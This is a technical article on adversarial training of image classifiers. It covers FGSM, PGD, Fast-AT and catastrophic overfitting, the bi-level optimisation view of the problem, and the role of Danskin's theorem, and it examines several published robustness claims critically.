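# Adversarial training as bi-level optimisation: what it explains about single-step defences and where its guarantees end

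## Adversarial training and its single-step shortcut

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier robust to small, deliberately chosen changes in its input. The network trains on images that an attack algorithm has just altered to raise the network's loss, with their original labels. The method addresses a weakness that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013): a change to a test image too small for a person to notice can make a deep network change its prediction. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Many of the same images also fooled networks with a different number of layers or different training data, so the weakness was not specific to one set of weights.

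In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network classified 99.2% of the evaluation images correctly, but an attack that takes one gradient computation per image reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

### What the attacker may change

A claim of robustness means little until one says which changes count. In the setting that most of this literature uses, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x under two rules. No pixel value may move by more than a fixed amount ε, and the result must still be a valid image. The perturbations that satisfy both rules form the set

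$$\mathcal{C} = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,\ \ x+\delta \in [0,1]^d\},$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry of δ and d is the number of pixel values. CIFAR-10, the benchmark of small colour photographs behind most of the numbers below, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. Geometrically C is a box: every coordinate has its own interval, and the choice in one coordinate does not restrict the choice in another.

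The usual setting for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. An 8-bit image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is divided by 255 to give a value between 0 and 1. The attacker may therefore raise or lower each colour value by at most eight of the 255 steps, about 3% of the range. A value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. A value of 3 can rise to 11 but can only fall to 0, because values cannot be negative. Attack code enforces this limit by clipping, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. A change of eight steps in one pixel would be harmless, but the attacker can change all 3,072 colour values in the image at once.

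### The min-max objective

Ordinary training picks weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside that objective:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{C}}\ \ell(\theta,\delta)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of images x and labels y, and ℓ(θ, δ) is the training loss, usually cross-entropy, on the perturbed image x + δ with its original label. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the perturbation in the box that maximises the loss for fixed weights. In the outer minimisation, the defender looks for the weights that minimise the average of this worst-case loss.

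If the inner maximum of this objective is small for some image, the loss is small at every point of the box, and no allowed attack can succeed on that image, including attacks not yet invented. This guarantee requires the true maximum, but for a deep network ℓ is not concave in δ, so gradient methods may stop at a local maximum well below it. Mądry and colleagues restarted a gradient attack from 100,000 random points in the box around each of several images and found that the local maxima lay far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would do little better, but acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist that such a search does not find.

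### One training iteration, and what it costs

In each iteration of adversarial training, the algorithm first draws a batch of images, freezes the weights and runs an attack on each image to get its δ. It then computes the gradient of the loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights θ and updates them, as in ordinary training.

In the second part, the algorithm treats each δ as a constant, although δ was computed using θ. The justification is Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient taken at an exact inner maximiser gives a descent direction for the whole min-max objective if the loss is continuously differentiable. Neither condition holds here, since common network layers have kinks and the attack only approximates the maximiser. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both gaps but pointed out that the adversarial loss fell steadily in their training runs.

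The attack itself comes in a cheap and an expensive version. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the cheap one, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

$$\delta = \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\,\ell(\theta,0)\big).$$

One pass of backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the full ε in that direction, however small its gradient is.

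Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each new point:

$$\delta^{k+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{C}}\Big(\delta^{k} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\,\ell(\theta,\delta^{k})\big)\Big).$$

The step size is α, and $\Pi_{\mathcal{C}}$ projects onto the box by clipping each coordinate to its interval. The attack increases the loss, so the "descent" in its name is on the negative loss. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point and took seven steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255. They also trained networks on FGSM examples. At large ε, these networks fitted those examples but had no robustness to PGD.

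Training for robustness to PGD takes a lot of computation because each PGD step needs its own backward pass. Seven-step training computes eight gradients per weight update, seven for the attack and one for the update itself. Single-step training computes two, and ordinary training computes one. By this count, a single-step epoch should take a quarter as long as a seven-step epoch. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) measured close to that ratio on one graphics card in *Fast is better than free*, with 25.4 seconds for a single-step epoch and 104.9 seconds for a seven-step epoch.

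### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a specified attack at a specified ε, and it depends heavily on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Within the same perturbation box, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

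All of these figures are upper bounds on true robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network gets right at every point of C. An attack tries only a few of those points, so it can miss one that fools the network. For very small networks, the exact value can be computed, and Wong and colleagues did so on MNIST at ε = 0.1. Their single-step-trained network scored 97.53% under PGD, and its verified accuracy was 96.8%. The gap is small there, but the same calculation takes too long for networks trained on anything larger than MNIST, so the size of the gap on CIFAR-10 is unknown.

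An attack can also fail against a network that is not robust. When the network assigns almost all probability to the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can round to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying the network's output scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to catch such cases. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

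- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that adjusts its own step size;
- the same procedure on a loss that rescaling the outputs does not affect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks in the ensemble fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published deterministic models. They measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, and the drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy under the first attack on the list and 0.00% under the second.

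AutoAttack has since become a standard test, though it too gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard for robust models, ranks them using AutoAttack and also calls for attacks tailored to particular defences, especially where AutoAttack flags a likely overestimate.

### Fast-AT

By 2020 most researchers had written off training against FGSM. Wong and colleagues revived it with a small change. They were looking at "free" adversarial training, a cheaper relative of PGD training that carries the perturbation from one batch over to the next, and they suspected that the carried-over perturbation helped simply because it was not zero. If so, a random start would do as well. The resulting algorithm, now usually called Fast-AT, does the following for each image:

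1. Draw a random start $\delta_0$, with every entry uniform between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at $x+\delta_0$ and take one signed step of size α = 1.25ε: $\delta = \delta_0 + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\,\ell(\theta,\delta_0))$.
3. Clip every entry of δ back to the interval from −ε to ε.
4. Update the weights with the gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,\delta)$, holding δ fixed.

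In practice, step 4 happens once per batch, on the average loss. The step of 1.25ε is longer than the largest allowed change, but it starts from a random point, so it doesn't always reach the limit. Suppose the gradient for some pixel value is positive. If that pixel's perturbation starts above −0.25ε, which happens five times in eight, the step overshoots and clipping sets the perturbation to ε. Otherwise it ends between 0.25ε and ε. The training examples therefore contain intermediate perturbations as well as extreme ones, whereas FGSM from a zero start moves every pixel value with a nonzero gradient by exactly ε.

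Wong and colleagues found that both the starting point and the step size mattered. The table gives their 2020 results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, averaged over three random seeds. PGD-50-10 is PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD-50-10 accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255, zero start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.37 |
| One step of 8/255, random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.33 |
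| One step of 10/255, random start (Fast-AT) | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.06 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The paper's claim that single-step training is "as effective" as PGD training needs qualification. Fast-AT matched the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published, and did so against a stronger attack. But in the same table, seven-step PGD scored 4.6 points higher than Fast-AT when trained with the same engineering improvements.

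Most of Fast-AT's headline speed-up had little to do with its single-step attack. Fast-AT reached 45% robust accuracy in 6.34 minutes, while the original PGD code took 4,965.71 minutes on the same hardware, nearly 800 times as long. But Wong and colleagues also used half-precision arithmetic, a different network, and a cyclic learning rate, which rises and then falls over a short run. PGD training with the same learning-rate schedule and arithmetic reached 45% in 17.49 minutes, so the single-step attack itself made training about 2.8 times faster. This is less than the fourfold speed-up per epoch because Fast-AT needed 15 epochs and PGD needed 10. The speed-up is still useful, and it carried over to larger images. On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, Fast-AT reached 43% robust accuracy in about 12 hours, compared with 52 hours for "free" training.

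Later tests cast doubt on the method's reliability. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than twenty fast methods on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs under common settings. Fast-AT, which they list as FGSM-RS, averaged 48.27% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 43.09% under AutoAttack. The standard deviation over three seeds was 5.33 points in both cases, so a single run may land well away from the average. PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.49% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Fast-AT kept its speed advantage, taking 1,902 seconds to PGD training's 7,027.

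The zeros in the table are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, in which a model suddenly loses robustness to multi-step attacks during single-step training. Its accuracy against the single-step attack stays high, and Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) observe in *SORA* that it can even rise above clean accuracy. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded a run of plain FGSM training in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. A random start makes the collapse less likely, but Wong and colleagues had no theory of why it helps or of what step size is too large.

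Part of the difficulty is that the min-max objective does not describe what Fast-AT does. Its single clipped step poorly approximates the maximum over the whole box. The algorithm is also not a standard min-max method that alternates between updating δ and θ, because it discards δ after every weight update and restarts from a new random point. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* that it was "not entirely clear which problem FAST-AT is actually solving".

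## From one min-max problem to two nested problems

Zhang and colleagues answer their own question by placing adversarial training in a larger family. In bi-level optimisation, one optimisation problem sits inside another, and the outer objective depends on the inner problem's solution:

$$\min_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\ f\big(u, v^*(u)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v^*(u)=\arg\min_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\ g(v,u).$$

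The lower-level problem is to minimise g over v with u held fixed, and its solution, v\*(u), depends on u. The upper-level problem is to minimise f over u, with v set to v\*(u). f and g can be any two functions, whether they conflict, agree or are largely unrelated.

A small example shows why the response matters. Let f = u² + (v − 1)² and g = (v − u)², with no constraints. The lower-level solution is v\*(u) = u, so the upper-level objective is u² + (u − 1)², which has its minimum of 0.5 at u = 0.5. Now suppose an algorithm repeatedly sets v to its best response and then takes a gradient step in u, treating v as a constant. The gradient it uses is 2u, which comes from the u² term alone, so it drives u to 0, where the objective is 1, even though it solves every lower-level problem exactly.

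In adversarial training, the weights θ take the place of u and the perturbation δ takes the place of v:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(\theta,\delta^*(\theta))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta^*(\theta)=\arg\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{C}}\ \ell_{\mathrm{atk}}(\theta,\delta).$$

The nested formulation adds an attack objective, $\ell_{\mathrm{atk}}$, which the attacker minimises. Each training image has its own box C and therefore its own lower-level problem, but all these problems share the same weights.

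The min-max problem is the special case $\ell_{\mathrm{atk}} = -\ell$. Minimising −ℓ over the box is the same as maximising ℓ over it, so ℓ(θ, δ\*(θ)) equals $\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{C}}\ell(\theta,\delta)$, and substituting this into the upper level gives the objective of Mądry and colleagues. If several perturbations tie for the maximum, it doesn't matter which one the attacker picks, because they all give the defender the same loss. With another attack objective, perturbations that are equally good for the attacker can give the defender different losses, so the problem is incomplete without a rule for which one the attacker picks.

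### Leader and follower

Game theorists call this structure a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower sees the move before responding. The defender leads by fixing the weights, and the attacker follows. In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) give the example of a spam filter that is already running when the spammer starts to reword emails. They distinguish two rules for cases where the follower has several equally good responses. The optimistic rule assumes the follower picks the one that is best for the leader, and the pessimistic rule assumes it picks the worst. They consider the pessimistic rule the sensible assumption for attacks on a deployed classifier.

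The idea is older than fast adversarial training. Benfield and colleagues build on a pessimistic bi-level model that Brückner and Scheffer published in 2011, also with the learner as leader. Brückner and Scheffer argued that zero-sum models often overstate the threat, because a fraudster's goal of making money from stolen account details is not simply the reverse of the filter's goal. Their solution method required the lower-level problem to be convex and have a unique solution, conditions that do not hold for deep networks.

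Zuo and colleagues brought the Stackelberg view to neural networks in 2021, in a paper on adversarial regularisation. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the aim was better generalisation in language tasks, not robustness in vision, and the method modelled the attacker as a fixed number of update steps that the training algorithm differentiates through. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless call their own paper the first to make "a rigorous connection between adversarial defense and BLO", their abbreviation for bi-level optimisation. Given the 2011 work, that claim should be read more narrowly. Zhang and colleagues added a treatment of attacks confined to a box, for networks whose loss is not concave in δ.

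### Two terms in the defender's gradient

To train by gradient descent on the bi-level problem, the defender needs the derivative of ℓ(θ, δ\*(θ)) with respect to θ. The weights enter this expression twice, once directly and once through the attacker's answer, so the chain rule gives two terms for each image:

$$\frac{d\,\ell(\theta,\delta^*(\theta))}{d\theta}=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,\delta^*)+\frac{d\delta^*(\theta)^{\top}}{d\theta}\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell(\theta,\delta^*).$$

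The direct term $\nabla_\theta\,\ell$ measures how the loss changes with the weights if the perturbation δ stays fixed. PGD training and Fast-AT compute only this term, since both treat δ as a constant during the weight update.

The second term accounts for the attacker's response. Its first factor, the implicit gradient, measures how each entry of δ\* changes with each weight. It is called implicit because δ\* usually has no explicit formula and is defined only as the solution of an optimisation problem. The second factor, $\nabla_\delta\,\ell$, measures how the loss changes with the perturbation. Their product is the change in loss that the defender causes indirectly, by making the attacker choose a different perturbation.

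For a network with ten million weights and a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 colour values, the implicit gradient has about 31 billion entries, so a practical algorithm has to compute the product without storing the matrix. The gradient may also not exist, because δ\* can jump from one part of the box to another as the weights change.

In the toy problem above, the direct term is 2u and the second term is 2(u − 1). The algorithm that held v constant went wrong because it dropped the second term. PGD training drops the corresponding term. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the attacker optimises and how well.

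### Danskin's theorem

Danskin's theorem is the classical answer for the min-max case. Fix one image and let $\varphi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{C}}\ell(\theta,\delta)$ be its worst-case loss. As Mądry and colleagues state it in their appendix, the theorem requires that $\mathcal{C}$ be nonempty and compact, that ℓ be differentiable in θ for every δ in $\mathcal{C}$, and that $\nabla_\theta\,\ell$ be continuous in θ and δ together. The constraint on the perturbation is a closed box, so it meets the compactness condition. The theorem does not require ℓ to be concave in δ.

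Under these conditions φ has a slope in every direction h, given by

$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta^*(\theta)}\ h^{\top}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,\delta),$$

where $\Delta^*(\theta)$ is the set of all maximisers at θ. If there is only one maximiser δ\*, then φ is differentiable at θ and its gradient is the direct term alone, $\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,\delta^*)$.

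A short argument shows why. Let δ\* be the only maximiser at θ, and let $\delta_h$ be a maximiser after the weights have moved to θ + h. The worst-case loss at θ + h is at least the loss that the old perturbation δ\* causes there. In the same way, the worst-case loss at θ is at least the loss that $\delta_h$ causes there. Together these give

$$\ell(\theta+h,\delta^*)-\ell(\theta,\delta^*)\ \le\ \varphi(\theta+h)-\varphi(\theta)\ \le\ \ell(\theta+h,\delta_h)-\ell(\theta,\delta_h).$$

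In each outer expression, the perturbation stays fixed and only the weights change. As h shrinks, $\delta_h$ approaches δ\* and both outer expressions approach $h^{\top}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,\delta^*)$, so the middle one does too. The argument does not involve differentiating δ\* with respect to θ, so the result holds even where the implicit gradient does not exist.

This holds only for very small changes in θ, so it does not justify keeping the perturbations fixed for long. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) studied the extreme case, in which defender and attacker take turns playing a full best response to each other. They proved that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier on a simple statistical model, although the game has a unique pure-strategy equilibrium, which is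 robust.

### Why the second term vanishes for an exact attack

One can also see the result in the chain rule itself, one coordinate at a time. Suppose the attacker maximises ℓ exactly, and the maximiser is unique and regular. Regular means here that ℓ is smooth around δ\*, curves strictly downwards along the coordinates that lie inside their intervals, and has a nonzero slope in every coordinate that lies at the end of its interval. Under these assumptions δ\* moves smoothly with θ, and the second term is a sum over the d coordinates:

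$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ \frac{d\delta_i^*}{d\theta}\cdot\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \delta_i}.$$

If a coordinate of δ\* lies strictly inside its interval, the slope ∂ℓ/∂δᵢ at δ\* is zero. Otherwise the attacker could raise the loss by nudging δᵢ one way or the other, and δ\* would not be a maximiser.

Now take a coordinate that clipping holds at the upper end of its interval, where the slope of the loss in δᵢ is still positive. The slope stays positive after a sufficiently small change in the weights θ, so the attacker's best choice is still the upper end. That end depends on the pixel value and on ε, but not on θ, so dδᵢ\*/dθ is zero. The same argument applies at the lower end, where the slope is negative.

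Every product in the sum contains a zero, so the sum is zero. This relies on the box staying fixed while the weights change. If its edges depended on θ, a clipped coordinate would move with them.

An example with two pixel values and a single weight θ between 0 and 1 makes this concrete. Let both perturbations range over [−1, 1], and let

$$\ell(\theta,\delta)=\theta\,\delta_1-\tfrac12(\delta_2-\theta)^2.$$

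The attacker pushes δ₁ to its limit of 1 and sets δ₂ = θ, so the worst-case loss is φ(θ) = θ, with slope 1. The direct term, δ₁ + (δ₂ − θ), is also 1 and therefore accounts for the whole slope. The second term is the dot product of the implicit gradient, (0, 1), and the gradient of ℓ in δ, (θ, 0), which is zero even though neither vector is zero.

Zhang and colleagues reach a different conclusion in their Appendix B. They agree that the second term disappears when δ is unconstrained, because the gradient of ℓ in δ is then zero at the maximum. They correctly observe that this gradient need not be zero under the constraint, as the entry θ in the example confirms. From this they infer that the term "cannot be omitted in general" even if $\ell_{\mathrm{atk}}=-\ell$. That inference fails because it overlooks the term's other factor. Wherever the constraint leaves a nonzero slope, it also stops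 that coordinate of δ from moving.

Two equations from the preceding appendix of the same paper settle the matter. Let the matrix B₀ pick out the clipped coordinates, with a plus sign for an upper end and a minus sign for a lower one. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which characterise optima under constraints, give $\nabla_\delta\,\ell = B_0^{\top}\mu$ for some vector μ when the attacker minimises −ℓ. The proof of Zhang and colleagues' main proposition also uses the fact that clipped coordinates stay on their bounds, which they write as $\frac{d\delta^{*\top}}{d\theta}B_0^{\top}=0$. Substituting the first equation into the second term gives

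$$\frac{d\delta^{*\top}}{d\theta}\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell=\frac{d\delta^{*\top}}{d\theta}\,B_0^{\top}\mu=0.$$

This is the same conclusion as the theorem that Mądry and colleagues had already stated for arbitrary compact sets, constraints included.

The error affects Fast-BAT less than one might expect, because that algorithm minimises a simplified attack objective instead of maximising ℓ exactly, and for such an attacker the second term is generally present. But the reason for computing the term changes. It is present because the lower-level problem is not the exact maximisation of ℓ, and it would be present even without the box constraint.

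### When the second term survives

We now keep the same two-pixel loss but replace the exact attacker with one that starts from zero and takes a single step of size 0.5 along the gradient itself, not its sign. The gradient of ℓ in δ at zero is (θ, θ), so the attack returns δ = (θ/2, θ/2), well inside the box. The loss there is 3θ²/8, and its slope in θ is 3θ/4. The direct term is δ₁ + (δ₂ − θ) = θ/2 − θ/2 = 0, so the entire slope comes from the second term. An algorithm that used only the direct term would leave θ unchanged, although a smaller θ would lower both the loss under this attack and the worst-case loss.

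So for an inexact attack, the full derivative differs from the direct term, and neither is the gradient of the worst-case loss, which is 1 in this example. The full derivative is the exact gradient of the loss under one attack procedure. Following it helps if that procedure approximates the worst case well. But it can also lead the defender to change the weights so that the procedure picks a weaker perturbation, which lowers that loss while the true maximum stays as high as before.

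When the attack has a separate objective, the term usually stays nonzero even if the attacker solves its problem perfectly, because at an unclipped coordinate the slope of $\ell_{\mathrm{atk}}$ is then zero but the slope of $\ell$ usually is not.

Kinks are a further complication, and a more serious one than researchers tend to acknowledge. Most of these networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero and makes the output scores piecewise linear in the input, so the loss is not differentiable everywhere. Within one linear piece, cross-entropy is a convex function of δ, and a convex function cannot peak strictly inside a region unless it is flat there. An unclipped coordinate of an exact maximiser will therefore typically sit at a kink, where the slope that ought to be zero isn't defined. Mądry and colleagues reply that the kinks form a set of measure zero, so training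 will never meet them. That would be a good reply if δ were drawn at random, but the attacker chooses δ to maximise the loss. PGD rarely lands exactly on the kink, so the code always returns a gradient, but only from one side of the kink.

### When two attacks tie

Danskin's theorem gives a gradient only where the maximiser is unique. Mądry and colleagues drew a corollary from it that doesn't require uniqueness: if δ̄ is any maximiser and the gradient g = $\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,\bar\delta)$ is nonzero, then −g is a descent direction for the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproves the corollary with a counterexample, in which a step along −g can raise the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate.

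The published proof sets h = g in the slope formula. Since δ̄ is one of the maximisers, the maximum over them is at least g·g, which is positive, so φ does rise along +g. The proof then concludes that φ falls along −g, which would follow if φ were differentiable. But when maximisers tie, φ can have a crease at θ, as |x| does at zero, and rise in both directions.

Suppose two perturbations, a and b, give the same loss, and the gradient of the loss with respect to two weights is (1, 0) under a and (−2, 1) under b. If the attack returns a, the defender steps along −(1, 0). This lowers the loss under a at rate 1 but changes the loss under b at rate (−2)(−1) + (1)(0) = 2, so the worst-case loss rises. If the attack returns b instead, the defender steps along −(−2, 1) = (2, −1). This lowers the loss under b at rate 5 but raises the loss under a at rate 2, so the worst-case loss also rises. Stepping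 against the average of the two gradients, (−0.5, 0.5), raises the worst-case loss too, because the loss under a rises at rate 0.5.

The direction −(0.1, 0.3) lowers both losses. Along it, the loss under a changes at rate −0.1, and the loss under b at rate 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The vector (0.1, 0.3) is 0.7 times the first gradient plus 0.3 times the second, and it is the shortest weighted average of the two. For any finite set of tied attacks, the negative of the shortest weighted average of their gradients is the direction of steepest descent. If that average has length zero, no direction lowers all the losses at once to first order.

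In the example, this sets adversarial training back only briefly. Suppose the two losses are linear and the defender keeps taking ordinary steps of size t, each against whichever attack is currently worse. The first step raises the worst-case loss by 2t. But b is now the unique maximiser, so the second step is against b, and the process corrects itself. After ten steps, seven against a and three against b, the defender has moved by (−t, −3t). Ten steps of size t along −(0.1, 0.3) lead to the same point, where the worst-case loss is t lower than at the start, but the ordinary steps raise that loss along the way. Real losses are not linear, and this outcome is not guaranteed for a deep network, but training can work even when a single step raises the loss.

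Exact ties are presumably rare in practice, but near-ties have much the same effect. Suppose the loss under b starts a small amount η below the loss under a. The maximiser is then unique, so the theorem applies and −(1, 0) is a true descent direction. But the two losses are equal after a step of length η/3, and any step longer than η/2 increases the worst-case loss. The maxima in Mądry and colleagues' restart experiments had almost equal losses, which gives some reason to expect near-ties.

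Latorre and colleagues used the corrected reading of the theorem to build a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which looks for an update direction that lowers the worst-case loss instead of using the gradient at one attack. They report that it finds better directions than a PGD adversary does, but its effect on actual training is limited. On CIFAR-10, networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations using batch statistics, gained robustness faster early in training than with PGD, and training was more stable. For networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, which is what most people train, PGD training still did better, and they write that current theory cannot explain this.

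Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) later tested DDi on text in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, using it to train the language model DeBERTa to classify film reviews. Under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, the model's accuracy was 56.54%, compared with 17.82% for ordinary training. But the DDi model assigned nearly 100% probability to almost every prediction, which leaves an attack with hardly any signal to follow. When Raina and colleagues rescaled the output scores to sensible confidence levels, searched for attacks on the rescaled model and tried them on the original, the original model's accuracy fell to 18.36%. The other three attacks showed the same pattern.

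Their ablations traced the overconfidence to a step in DDi that normalises the gradient. Adding gradient normalisation alone to ordinary training raised accuracy under TextFooler to 47.22%, and rescaling removed that gain too. Volkan Cevher co-authored both papers, so the criticism isn't hostile. The result concerns text classifiers and doesn't show that the early gains on CIFAR-10 were illusory. But a better descent direction and a normalised gradient are separate changes, so an evaluation of DDi should test for the effect of normalisation before crediting the descent direction.

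### What an approximate maximiser does to the theorem

PGD supplies only the point where its search stopped. Mądry and colleagues address this by shrinking the set of allowed perturbations. If PGD has found a local maximum, that point is the global maximum within some smaller region around it, and the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region. If the maximiser there is unique, the weight update lowers the loss this attacker can cause. This justifies the claim that training makes progress against the attack it found, but it does not cover the rest of the box, where the worst case may be.

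If $\nabla_\theta\,\ell$ varies smoothly with δ, a perturbation close to the true maximiser gives a weight gradient close to the true one. A perturbation with nearly the maximal loss may not, because it can be far from the maximiser. For example, the tied attacks a and b have identical losses, but their weight gradients point in largely opposite directions.

The evidence for PGD is that the maxima it finds have similar losses. However, the maxima that Mądry and colleagues found were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. The similar losses support using PGD to estimate the worst-case loss, but they are much weaker support for the weight gradient computed at whichever maximum PGD reaches.

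Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, warn that an update based on a substantially suboptimal attack can be misleading, and note that practitioners generally stop the attack early anyway. They examined how many iterations two of the attacks in AutoAttack need to find their best values on 88 CIFAR-10 images. The number varied widely from image to image, and the default limit mostly stopped the search too soon. Even their extended limit of 500 iterations was sometimes too short. Attacks used in training get far fewer steps than these, which are used for evaluation, where running time matters less.

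## How one attack step solves a linearised problem

Zhang and colleagues explain Fast-AT by changing the attacker's problem into one that a single step solves exactly. They replace the attacker's loss with a linear model around a chosen perturbation z, the linearisation point. For an attacker who wants to raise the training loss, the usual linear model is the first-order Taylor expansion

$$\ell(\theta,\delta)\ \approx\ \ell(\theta,z)+g^{\top}(\delta-z),\qquad g=\nabla_\delta\,\ell(\theta,z).$$

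Each entry of g is the slope of the loss at z with respect to one pixel value. A linear function has the same slopes everywhere, so the attacker needs only one gradient computation to maximise it over the box. Whether the resulting perturbation also raises the real loss depends on how close to linear that loss is across the box.

### FGSM from the linear model alone

Suppose the attacker maximises the linear model over the ε-box and nothing else. Leaving aside the limits on valid pixel values, the problem is to maximise $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$ with every $\delta_i$ between −ε and ε. Each term involves one coordinate, so the attacker can treat the coordinates separately, choosing ε where the slope is positive and −ε where it is negative:

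$$\delta=\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

With z = 0 this is FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy derived this way in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The magnitudes of the slopes affect only the predicted rise in the loss, which is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. That sum grows with the number of pixels. If the average absolute slope over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image were 0.01, the predicted rise at ε = 8/255 would be about 0.96, even though each value contributes only a tiny part of it.

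For logistic regression the answer is exact, because the loss is an increasing function of a single linear score. With labels y of 1 or −1, weights w and bias b, the worst-case loss is

$$\log\!\big(1+\exp(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y(w^{\top}x+b))\big),$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25.

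The sign in FGSM comes from the shape of the constraint set. If the limit applied to the Euclidean length of δ instead, the same linear model would give εg/‖g‖₂, which keeps the relative sizes of the slopes. If it applied to the sum of absolute changes, the attacker would use all of ε on the pixel value with the steepest slope.

### One full Frank-Wolfe step

The Frank-Wolfe method, which comes from convex optimisation, repeats this calculation. At each iteration it maximises the linear model over the constraint set and then moves part of the way towards the maximiser $\bar\delta^{k}$:

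$$\delta^{k+1}=\delta^{k}+\gamma_k\big(\bar\delta^{k}-\delta^{k}\big),\qquad 0\le\gamma_k\le 1.$$

The new point lies between two points of the box, so it needs no clipping. The maximiser over the box is ε·sign(g), and a step with γ = 1 lands on that point. One full step from zero is therefore FGSM, as *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2018) points out. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) gives the standard schedule as γₖ = 2/(k+2), which starts with γ₀ = 1. A multi-step Frank-Wolfe attack that starts from zero and uses this schedule therefore reaches the FGSM point in its first step and adjusts the perturbation in later steps.

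Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, proved that the final perturbation is a weighted average of the signed gradients along the way, multiplied by ε. After two steps of the standard schedule it is

$$\delta=\varepsilon\big(\tfrac13 s_0+\tfrac23 s_1\big),$$

where s₀ and s₁ are the signs of the gradient at zero and at the FGSM corner. Where the two signs agree, the pixel value moves by the full ε. Where they differ, it moves by only ε/3. If no sign ever changes, the attack ends at the FGSM corner however many steps it takes. The Euclidean length of δ, relative to its maximum of ε√d, therefore measures how stable the signs are.

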